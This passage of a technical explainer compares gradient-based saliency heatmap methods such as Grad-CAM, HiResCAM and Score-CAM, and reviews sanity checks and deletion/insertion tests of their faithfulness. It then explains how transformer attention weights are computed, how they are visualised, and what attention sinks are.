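The weights in the example are 2 and −2, and the map is [[4,−2],[−2,4]]. Its values add up to 4, as HiResCAM's do, and the two totals match whenever the feature maps have no negative values. But half of the positive heat is still in the bottom right cell, which contributed nothing.

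Ablation-CAM computes its weights without gradients. It sets one whole feature map to zero, recalculates the class score, and uses the drop, divided by the original score, as that map's weight. Removing A1 lowers the score from 4 to −4, which gives A1 a weight of 2. Removing A2 raises the score from 4 to 8, which gives A2 a weight of −1. These weights measure both effects correctly, but the resulting map, [[4,−1],[−1,4]], has the same false heat because the weight applies to every cell of A1, while the network uses only the top left cell of A1.

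Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, which darkens everything outside the active regions. It weights each feature map by comparing the class score of the darkened photograph with that of a baseline picture, then applies a softmax, which makes all the weights positive. As a result, any cell where at least one feature map is active gets some heat, and the heatmap cannot show evidence against the class.

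Score-CAM is also slow. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) measured 4.036 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.028 for Grad-CAM, 0.046 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.027 for XGrad-CAM. Score-CAM therefore took about 144 times as long as Grad-CAM, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a factor of only about eight on their setup. Group-CAM, which masks the photograph with groups of similar feature maps, took 0.498 seconds. Eshghi and colleagues list several other faster alternatives, including ReciproCAM, which reportedly runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM.

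Fusion-CAM merges a cleaned-up Grad-CAM map with a Score-CAM map and takes slightly longer than Score-CAM alone. Both maps can highlight cells that the network does not use, and the merging step does not check for this.

### When the gradient is flat

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be zero even when the feature is essential. This is called *saturation*. Suppose a score equals 10·(a + b), capped at 10, where a and b are two feature-map values. A network can compute this with a single ReLU. If a = b = 1, the sum is well above the 1 needed to reach the cap, so both gradients are zero. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore assign no importance to either feature, even though removing both would lower the score from 10 to 0.

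Taking gradients of the class score instead of the probability avoids saturation in the softmax, but units inside the network can still saturate. *Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photograph of a letter opener. The four patches that Grad-CAM ranked highest missed the object's distinguishing regions and had little effect on the network's prediction.

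Ablation-CAM does not solve the problem in this example, because it gives both features a weight of zero. Removing either a or b alone leaves the score at 10, since the other is enough. Score-CAM does better because it tests each feature by itself. If one mask keeps only the evidence for a and another only the evidence for b, both give a score of 10, and the two features get equal positive weights.

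*Integrated gradients*, an older method, starts from a baseline such as a black picture and gradually changes it into the real one. It averages each value's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the value. In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1. Each gradient is 10 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 5. Each feature gets a credit of 5, and the credits add up to 10, the full change in the score.

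Integrated Grad-CAM applies this idea by computing gradients at a series of steps, typically 20, between the baseline and the photograph, which takes about 20 times as much computation as Grad-CAM. At each step, it still combines the gradients of a feature map into one number, so it addresses saturation but not the problem caused by averaging.

*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) describes a version that addresses both. It starts from blank feature maps instead of a blank picture and calculates a separate credit for every location. A location that never affects the score gets zero. In the earlier two-by-two example, this gives [[8,−2],[−2,0]], the same as HiResCAM, because the gradients don't change along the path. The method needs to rerun only the layers above the chosen one.

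The choice of baseline also causes errors. With a black baseline, the dark parts of an object hardly change along the path, so the method underestimates their importance. Expected Grad-CAM therefore draws its baselines at random from a reference set of images and averages over them, with some smoothing. Buono and colleagues compared it with other CAM methods on 19 quality measures and report that it did significantly better. Its final step still averages over all locations, so it too gives each feature map a single weight.

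### Finer grids and wide receptive fields

LayerCAM was designed to make earlier layers usable, since their grids are finer. It multiplies gradients and feature maps cell by cell, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero:

L(i,j) = ReLU(Σₖ ReLU(Gₖ(i,j)) · Aₖ(i,j))

In the two-by-two example, LayerCAM produces [[8,0],[0,0]], which removes the false heat. It differs from HiResCAM when evidence for and against the class falls in the same cell. If one feature map contributes 8 there and another contributes −6, HiResCAM shows the sum, 2, while LayerCAM shows 8.

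*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes how LayerCAM combines maps from several layers to get finer detail. This adds little computation because all the gradients come from the same backward pass. Eshghi and colleagues also review Augmented Grad-CAM, which makes maps for several shifted or rotated copies of a photograph and combines them into one sharper map. It requires a separate pass for each copy. Sharper maps are not necessarily more accurate. HiResCAM's guarantee does not extend to earlier layers, and LayerCAM has no similar guarantee.

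Enlarging the heatmap adds a smaller error. In the masked network, the nine blank rows make up 64% of HiResCAM's grid, but only 61% of the enlarged map is blank, because blending neighbouring cells spreads some heat into the blank area.

Earlier layers also have smaller receptive fields, so each cell depends more on the pixels directly under it. The extreme case is to apply HiResCAM to the pixels themselves. Draelos and Carin note that this is the same as gradient times input, an existing method whose maps are so noisy that in practice they look much alike for different classes. None of the variants described here removes this trade-off between a coarse map of what the network computed in its later layers and a precise map that is hard to read.

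### Maps that add up to the score

HiResCAM usually ends with the same ReLU as Grad-CAM. In the example, it turns [[8,−2],[−2,0]] into [[8,0],[0,0]], so a viewer cannot tell the two cells that lowered the score from the one that did nothing. The displayed values also add up to 8, twice the actual score. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) criticises CAM for both problems. CAM can assign zero to a location even though changing the value there would change the output, and its values don't add up to the predicted probability.

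CALM, the alternative proposed there, trains the classifier with an additional variable that represents the location of the decisive evidence. This makes the heatmap part of the prediction, but the developer has to retrain the network, which isn't necessary when skipping the ReLU.

*Completeness* requires an explanation's values to add up to the model's output. In versions with a baseline, they must add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline. HiResCAM satisfies completeness under the conditions of its proof, apart from the bias. FullGrad, another gradient-based method, includes the contributions of biases throughout the network, so its total equals the output exactly.

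In *Not All CAMs Are Complete*, Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2026) connect completeness to faithfulness through a measure called *infidelity*. To calculate it, one changes the input in many random ways, uses the explanation to predict each change in the score, and averages the squared errors. They show that Integrated Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad-CAM, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, are the same method with different random changes. They then derive the weights with the lowest possible infidelity and prove that weights are optimal in this sense if and only if they satisfy completeness. Expected Grad-CAM is their practical version of these optimal weights.

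Methods based on SmoothGrad are not optimal because they violate completeness. In the saturation example, adding a little noise to a = b = 1 leaves the sum above the level where the score stops rising, so the gradients and their average are still zero.

The proof assumes that infidelity measures faithfulness, and infidelity depends on the choice of random changes. Haddad (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Anyone can rescale a map until its total is right, and several methods that violate completeness do well in tests of faithfulness.

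The disagreement is partly about definitions. Haddad is criticising a requirement on the total alone. Buono and colleagues (2024) define completeness much more strictly, requiring the map to predict how the score changes with each change to the input. XGrad-CAM's map in the two-by-two example, [[4,−2],[−2,4]], has the right total of 4, but it predicts that erasing the bottom right cell would lower the score by 4, when the score would not change. Haddad proposes that the values should also add up approximately within smaller regions of the map, which would expose this error too.

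## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

HiResCAM's guarantee covers only some networks, and the experiment with the partly blinded VGG-16 needed a specially built network. For an ordinary trained network, researchers have to test heatmaps indirectly. They either damage the network and check that the map changes, or damage the picture and check that the class score changes as expected from the map.

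### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains what a network learned should change when random numbers replace the network's trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, from the layer that computes the class scores down to the first filters. After each step, they redrew the maps for the same photographs and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

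Grad-CAM and the plain pixel gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The stripes and pointed ears in a Guided Grad-CAM picture can therefore appear even if the network has learned nothing about cats.

Grad-CAM passed the test, but that result depends partly on how similarity is measured. By the structural similarity index, which compares the local patterns of two pictures, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to their originals as the maps of the two failing methods did. The result for integrated gradients also depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and the maps were also similar by a rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change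 that someone looking only at the pictures would have missed.

Networks with random weights can produce sensible-looking maps because of how convolution works. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a picture, sets negative values to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient depends on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive value. In an area of even colour, the same positions do so for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, those positions change, so the edge shows up in the map even if the weights are random. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly like the maps of some saliency methods.

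### Training on random labels

In the second test from 2018, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network on it until it got more than 95% of the training images right. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A good method should produce different maps for the two networks. If the map for a CT scan looks the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

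They ran this test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM's maps changed and broke up into separate patches. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, and a viewer could easily accept this as a reasonable explanation.

### Why passing is not enough

A map must pass both tests to explain a model, but passing them is not enough. A method that filled the map with random numbers computed from the weights would pass the first test and explain nothing. Grad-CAM itself passes, yet it highlighted a strip of the image that the modified VGG-16 could not use.

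*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) raises the same problem with the weight test, that noise in an explanation can improve its score. It also objects to how the test scrambles the network. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so places with strong filter responses can still influence the scrambled network's output. A faithful map of that network should then partly resemble the original map, and a method with little noise scores lower for correctly showing this.

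The choice of pictures also affects the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network's map should highlight the digit too. If the two networks' maps look similar, we therefore learn little about the method that drew them.

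Researchers designed tasks in which the right map should look different from an untrained network's map. In one, they erased the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for an untrained one.

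Guided backpropagation maps can therefore reflect the model in some cases. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The original failure still matters for ordinary single-object photographs, where a guided backpropagation map cannot show whether the network has learned anything. Chaszczewicz (2023) concludes more broadly in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that method, model and task interact, so no result from such a check holds for every task.

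### Scrambling only the classifier

The weight test can still expose methods whose heatmaps don't depend on the classifier. In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to their brain-tumour classifier, using 60 scans and five random draws of new weights. They first randomised only the head, the last part of the network, which turns feature maps into class scores. The network could then no longer classify the scans.

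The average rank correlation with the original maps was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.683 for Grad-CAM++, 0.487 for XGrad-CAM, 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for HiResCAM. These averages use absolute values, so even unrelated maps would score somewhat above zero.

Eigen-CAM uses only the feature maps, which scrambling the head does not change. LayerCAM uses gradients but discards the negative ones. The remaining random positive gradients probably average out over hundreds of feature maps, so the result looks much like a plain sum of those maps. HiResCAM follows the effect of small changes in the feature maps more closely than LayerCAM does, and its maps changed a great deal, so the objection that a faithful map should keep some resemblance does not justify LayerCAM's result.

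Even so, LayerCAM was the best existing method at placing its hottest point on the tumour, doing so in 30.7% of scans, compared with 19.9% for Grad-CAM. The weight test is slightly unfair to LayerCAM because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran it on the last convolutional layer, although its designers meant it for earlier layers too. When they scrambled deeper layers as well, most of the gradient-based methods ended up between 0.26 and 0.36. Results varied more between random draws than between methods, so the test could not rank those methods.

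### Deleting and restoring pixels

The deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the network unchanged. The deletion test removes pixels from hottest to coldest and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better, because removing the evidence the network uses should make the probability fall quickly.

Suppose a picture has four patches and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time in one map's order lowers this to 0.3, then to 0.1, where it stays. The area under the curve of probability against the fraction of patches removed is (0.45 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.25, with the two end points counted at half. Removing them in a second map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. The first map's area is smaller because it puts the patches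 that support "dog" nearer the top of its order.

Unlike deletion, insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the hottest pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. A map can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, if a dog's face and body are each enough for the label, restoring the face brings the probability back at once, but deleting the face barely lowers it.

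Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, ran both measures on 200 pictures of hand signs, blurring pixels instead of removing them. As a control, they also ranked the pixels at random.

| Order of pixels | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

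Both methods beat the control, and Grad-CAM beat Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ maps looked better, with tight spots on the fingers, while Grad-CAM's covered the whole hand and a little beyond it. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that their network uses the whole hand, so the sharper maps omit part of what it relies on. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also found Grad-CAM++ worse than Grad-CAM on both measures, on brain scans and on everyday photographs. The result has held across three image sets and three networks, which makes it one of the more consistent findings in the field.

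### Average drop in confidence

Another common test multiplies the picture by its heatmap, which keeps hot regions visible and darkens the rest. The *average drop* is the average percentage by which this lowers the network's confidence, so lower is better. In the hand-sign study it was 53.71% for Grad-CAM and 97.40% for Grad-CAM++. A companion measure is the percentage of pictures for which confidence rises instead, which was 7.5% for Grad-CAM and 0.5% for Grad-CAM++.

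These two figures are weaker evidence than the deletion and insertion areas. A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere would leave the picture unchanged and get a perfect average drop of zero, although it explains nothing. Broad maps benefit for the same reason. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels, so spreading the heat does not help. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues left out average drop and its companion because earlier researchers had found a flaw in them.

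### The problem of unnatural pictures

All these measures give the network images of a kind it wasn't trained on. If someone covers a tumour with a black square and the network's answer changes, the cause may be the missing tumour or the square itself.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the 2026 breast MRI study, measured how much this matters. It tested a transformer that classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model's accuracy was only 57% on 116 test scans, though a faithful map should reflect a weak model as well as a strong one. The study compared seven saliency methods under four ways of removing a patch. Three filled the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, *attention masking*, works only in transformers and excludes the patch from the network's computation entirely.

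| Replacement | Random | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The figures are deletion areas, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a transformer method that combines attention weights with gradients. With black patches, every method looked about as good as a random order, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM did much better than a random order. Testing only with black patches would have made Grad-CAM's maps look worthless, probably because black patches disturb this network wherever they fall.

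Grad-CAM also did better than HiResCAM here, whereas HiResCAM had the better average deletion and insertion scores in the brain-scan study and on everyday photographs. Grad-CAM's better result does not contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, which excludes transformers, but a ranking from one kind of network may not hold for another.

Comparing Grad-CAM with plain attention weights can also mislead, because a Grad-CAM map is specific to one class, while a plot of attention weights is the same for every class. When the study averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's lead thus came from being class-specific. The ranking also depended on the length of the test, as Gradient Attention Rollout did better than Grad-CAM over the first 30% of the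 deletions (0.110 against 0.117).

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues introduced remove-and-retrain in 2019. The method draws a heatmap for every training picture, removes the hottest pixels from the picture, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures so that they are not unfamiliar to it. If the maps marked the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that several saliency methods did hardly better on this test than a random ranking.

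However, the new network can learn to use different evidence from the original. If the original recognised birds by their beaks and the maps correctly marked the beaks, a new network might learn to recognise birds by their feet and stay just as accurate. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped grey patch is still a good clue. Later researchers therefore fill the holes with more natural values.

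Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, mention two practical limits of the test. It requires a new round of training for every amount of removal. It also evaluates a method over a whole dataset rather than on a single map, so it is little help to a doctor with one scan and one heatmap.

### When the measures disagree

If all these measures captured faithfulness, they should roughly agree. Tomsett and colleagues tested this with a small CNN and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared four saliency methods, with an edge detector as a baseline. When they removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with the dataset's average colour, gradient times input ranked highest, but SHAP did when the replacement colours were random.

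They then removed the least relevant pixels first, which should keep the probability high for as long as possible. The ranking nearly reversed, with the edge detector and a similar-looking method doing best and gradient times input coming last. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, did well because it gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those with an average colour removes little information.

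The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured the agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every picture ranks the methods identically and 0 if the rankings are random. Their highest value was 0.48, and people often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a method's next map will be good. They did not test Grad-CAM, so their results show that such measures can be unreliable, but not how unreliable they are for Grad-CAM.

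Grad-CAM had the same problem in *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), a study of diseased leaves. On 200 images, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, slightly better than the 0.902 of a random order. But their deletion areas were 0.356 and 0.340, much worse than the random order's 0.225. Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so removing one highlighted region leaves plenty of evidence.

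That is plausible, and it points to a weakness of the control. Random deletion makes small holes all over the leaf, while deletion guided by a heatmap removes one solid area, so the two differ in the shape of the damage as well as its location. Still, the researchers treated insertion and average drop as more informative, and a test is of little use if researchers can set it aside when it goes badly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues likewise blamed unnatural pictures when the finer version of their map did poorly on deletion in brain scans, with some support, since the disadvantage disappeared on everyday photographs.

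### Accuracy, architecture and the quality of maps

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* examined whether more accurate networks also give more faithful heatmaps. It compared 90 model states, which came from training three CNNs on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes and saving them at ten points in training. The accuracy of these states ranged from about 10% to 80%.

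Grad-CAM's faithfulness did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy in any of the three CNNs. The faithfulness of CRAFT, a method that looks for recurring visual concepts instead of drawing one heatmap per picture, improved with training in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt and was higher in both than in VGG16. The study therefore provides no evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful on newer networks.

However, as accuracy rose in VGG16 and ResNet50, the Grad-CAM maps became more concentrated and more sensitive to small changes in the picture. A well-trained VGG16 can therefore produce compact maps that are less stable than the diffuse ones it produced early in training. According to the study's abstract, sensitivity falls with training in the more complex networks, but Grad-CAM's measured sensitivity rose strongly in ResNet50. The weight test did not help compare the 90 states because Grad-CAM scored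 zero or close to it in all of them, and according to the study, these particular scores are unsuited to Grad-CAM.

### What to run before trusting a map

Most of these checks need no training and take little time on an ordinary network. Users should run them on their own model and pictures, because results from other networks transfer poorly. It also helps to decide in advance which results would count as a failure.

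1. Scramble the classifier head, redraw the maps for a few dozen pictures, and compute their rank correlation with the originals. If the maps hardly change, choose another method.
2. Draw the map for a rival class as well. If the two maps look the same, the heat does not explain why the network preferred one class to the other.
3. Run deletion and insertion on a few hundred pictures with at least two replacements, such as blurring and the average colour. Compare the results with a random order of patches about as large as the map's own cells, so that the damage has a similar shape. Look at the spread over pictures and not just at the average.
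4. For a single map that matters, cover the hottest region and record the drop in the class score. Then cover several cooler regions of the same size. If the score falls as much for those, the map has not found what the network depends on in that picture.

These checks can catch an honest mistake, but a developer can tune a model to produce misleading maps. A buyer who has reason to distrust the supplier needs to test the model's behaviour on new pictures, for example by changing the background but not the object.

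## How attention weights are computed and drawn

To read an attention map, it helps to know which step of the network produces the weights and what happens afterwards.

### From tokens to weights

In BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, an attention head multiplies a token's 768 numbers by three learned matrices, which gives three lists of 64 numbers, the token's *query* q, *key* k and *value* v. The head sets its weights by comparing queries with keys, and then uses the weights to mix the values. To update token i, it computes

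sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the products. The head divides the result by √d to get a score, where d is the length of each list. In BERT-base, d is 64, so √d is 8. The second line applies the softmax to the scores to get the attention weights. The output oᵢ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

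Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product of q and k by √d, where d is the length of each list, because longer lists tend to produce larger dot products. If the numbers in q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has a standard deviation of √d. Large dot products make the softmax put almost all the weight on one token, which makes the softmax's gradients tiny and slows training.

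Suppose a toy attention head updates "chase" in the three-token text "dogs chase balls". The query for "chase" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so d is 4 and the head divides each dot product by √d = 2. Each value vector has only two numbers, to keep the example short.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
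| chase | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| balls | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |

The output is 0.665·(1, 0) + 0.090·(0, 1) + 0.245·(0, 4), or about (0.67, 1.07). Without the division by 2, "dogs" would have had a weight of 0.867.

The other heads in the layer do the same with their own matrices. A single head would have to average all the information for a token into one mixture, so Vaswani and colleagues used several heads, which can each take different information from different positions. BERT-base joins the 12 outputs into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by another learned matrix, the *output projection*, which determines how each head's output affects the token.

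### What the weights leave out

An attention map shows only the weights α. In the example, "dogs" has by far the highest weight, but "balls" contributes more to the output because its value vector is four times as long. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe the query and key matrices as capturing where a head moves information from, and the value and output matrices as capturing what it moves. An attention map shows only where the information comes from.

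A drawing of attention weights also omits the *residual connection*, which adds the token's old numbers to the output of the attention step. "Chase" gives itself a weight of only 0.090, but its old numbers are still added to the result. Clark and colleagues found that most of BERT's heads put little weight on the token they are updating, but this doesn't mean the model discards that token.

The map also doesn't show the feed-forward layer, the small network that follows attention. In Vaswani and colleagues' translation model, this layer expanded each token's 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and reduced the result to 512.

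### Grids, lines and thumbnails

The simplest display is a grid with a row for each token that the head updates and a column for each token it takes information from. Darker cells usually mean higher weights. In the example, the row for "chase" is 0.665, 0.090, 0.245. The weights in each row add up to 1, but a column can add up to much more if many tokens put weight on the same one. In models such as GPT-2, which generate text from left to right, a *causal mask* gives all later tokens a weight of zero, so the grid is empty above the diagonal.

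*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a free tool with three displays. Its head view shows the text twice, side by side, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right. Heavier lines mean higher weights, and colours identify the heads. The user can select one token, or show only the lines from one sentence to another.

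The model view shows a thumbnail for every head, with layers as rows and heads as columns. This makes 144 thumbnails for BERT-base and 384 for BERT-large. Vig suggests using this view to find heads that compare two sentences, whose thumbnails have a recognisable cross-hatched shape.

The neuron view shows the individual numbers in the queries and keys. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decreased with distance. The queries were almost the same for every token but the first, so the weights depended mainly on position and hardly on the words. Someone who saw only the lines for one sentence could easily have mistaken the pattern for a linguistic one.

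None of these views includes the value vectors, which Vig left for future work. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys from many inputs together to give a more global picture than one sentence can. It does this for BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer.

A drawing of attention weights can mislead because a head that spreads its weight evenly over 128 tokens gives each less than 0.01, which makes its lines too faint to see. Clark and colleagues found several such broad heads in BERT's lower layers, and each outputs a rough average of the whole text. BERT also splits some words into pieces, about 8% in Clark and colleagues' data. To draw a grid of whole words, they added the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, which keeps every row's total at 1.

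### One head or the average

Many published figures show a single grid of attention weights, taken from one head or averaged over several. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its weight on the previous token and another puts 0.9 on [SEP]. Their average puts about 0.45 on each, a pattern that neither head has. Averaging also counts every head equally, although the output projection may make one head affect the layer's output far more than another.

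Showing one head avoids the blur but makes it easy for researchers to pick a head that happens to fit their expectations. If each of the 144 heads had a 5% chance of matching a given interpretation of a sentence by accident, about seven would match on average. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the head on one set of sentences and testing it on another, or by reporting how many heads they examined.

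Leaving out special tokens also changes how the weights look. If a head puts 0.90 on [SEP], 0.08 on "dog" and 0.02 elsewhere, removing [SEP] and rescaling the row raises "dog" to 0.80, so the head appears to focus on one word even though it gave little weight to the words in the sentence.

### Five recurring patterns

BERT produces many attention grids, but they seem to repeat a few patterns. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted them into five types in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*.

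| Type | Appearance | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Dark columns | Weight on the special tokens [CLS] and [SEP] |
| Diagonal | Dark line along the diagonal | Weight on the previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | Both of the above | A mixture of the two |
| Block | Dark squares | Weight within each of two texts |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed shape | Depends on the input |

They labelled about 400 grids by hand and trained a CNN with eight convolutional layers to recognise the types. Its F1 score, which combines the rates of false alarms and misses, was 0.86 out of 1 on the labelled grids. They then ran the CNN on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven language tasks, using copies of BERT fine-tuned for those tasks. The share of grids classed as heterogeneous ranged from 32% for a set of paraphrases to 61% for pairs of questions from the website Quora.

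Kovaleva and colleagues treated these shares as an upper limit on the proportion of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators, because an irregular grid may not reflect grammar or anything else useful. They had expected some of the vertical stripes to mark nouns, verbs or negations, but almost all of them marked [CLS] in the early layers and [SEP] in the later ones.

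Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, found similar types without hand labelling. For each of the larger BERT's 384 heads, they computed 21 numbers, which were the head's average weights on special tokens and punctuation, on the token itself, and on tokens at various distances. They then clustered the heads into four groups. About 26% were dense (with widely spread weights), 26% were diagonal, 34% were both dense and vertical, and 13% were vertical.

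When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, over 95% of the assignments stayed the same, so the types are not just an artefact of Kovaleva and colleagues' labels. Three or five groups were also stable, and Guan and colleagues chose four because people could interpret them, so the number of types is partly a matter of choice. Their four types don't include a block type, probably because they measured distance and not which text a token belongs to.

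### Why BERT puts so much weight on [SEP]

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, over half of all attention goes to [SEP]. This token usually occurs twice in a 128-token input, so an even spread would give it about 1.6%. When heads update [SEP], they put more than 90% of their weight on [SEP] tokens. This counts against an explanation that Clark and colleagues considered, that [SEP] collects a summary of the text for other tokens to read, because heads should then spread their weight over the whole text when updating it.

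Clark and colleagues proposed that weight on [SEP] is a *no-op*, a way of doing nothing, since a head's weights have to add up to 1 even if no token in the sentence is relevant to it. For example, one head in layer 8 links objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it puts most of its weight on [SEP].

"What Does BERT Look At?" computes the gradient of the model's error in predicting masked words with respect to each attention weight. The gradients for [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to it becomes high, so slightly more or less weight on [SEP] hardly changes the predictions.

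The small gradients are good evidence that BERT makes little use of what these heads read from [SEP]. From the formula for oᵢ, the gradient for a weight is the dot product of vⱼ and the gradient at the head's output, so a short value vector is enough to make it small. But this gradient treats the other weights as fixed, whereas the softmax shifts any weight taken from [SEP] to other tokens. Small gradients therefore don't show that BERT would work as well if [SEP] were unavailable.

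### Attention sinks in later models

Vig saw the same thing in GPT-2, where many heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it was. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens *attention sinks* and showed that quality collapsed without them. To save memory on long texts, developers had let models keep only the most recent tokens, which meant dropping the first ones. Keeping those few initial tokens as well let models process texts of up to 4 million tokens.

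*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, treats BERT's [SEP] and the first token in later models as examples of attention sinks, tokens that collect surplus weight. With a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to, which makes it a convenient sink. Vision transformers have no such mask, and their sinks are often background patches. A bright patch of sky in their attention maps is therefore weak evidence that the model used the sky to recognise anything.

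It is less clear why training produces sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks stop deep models from mixing tokens together until the tokens become hard to tell apart. When they replaced one word in a prompt to the language model Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens if they had removed the special token at the start. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put an average of at least 0.8 of their attention weight on the first token rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. This fits the theory, since the larger models are deeper and mix tokens more times, but the models also differ in other ways.

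Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths and concluded that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and common in models trained on longer ones.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch and found sinks in 46% of heads in the standard version. Adding a *gate*, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output depending on the current token, cut that share to between 4.5% and 6.4%, and the models predicted text just as well. Gates that ignored the input left the share above 40%. Sinks therefore seem to substitute for a way to turn a head off, which is close to what Clark and colleagues had proposed for BERT.

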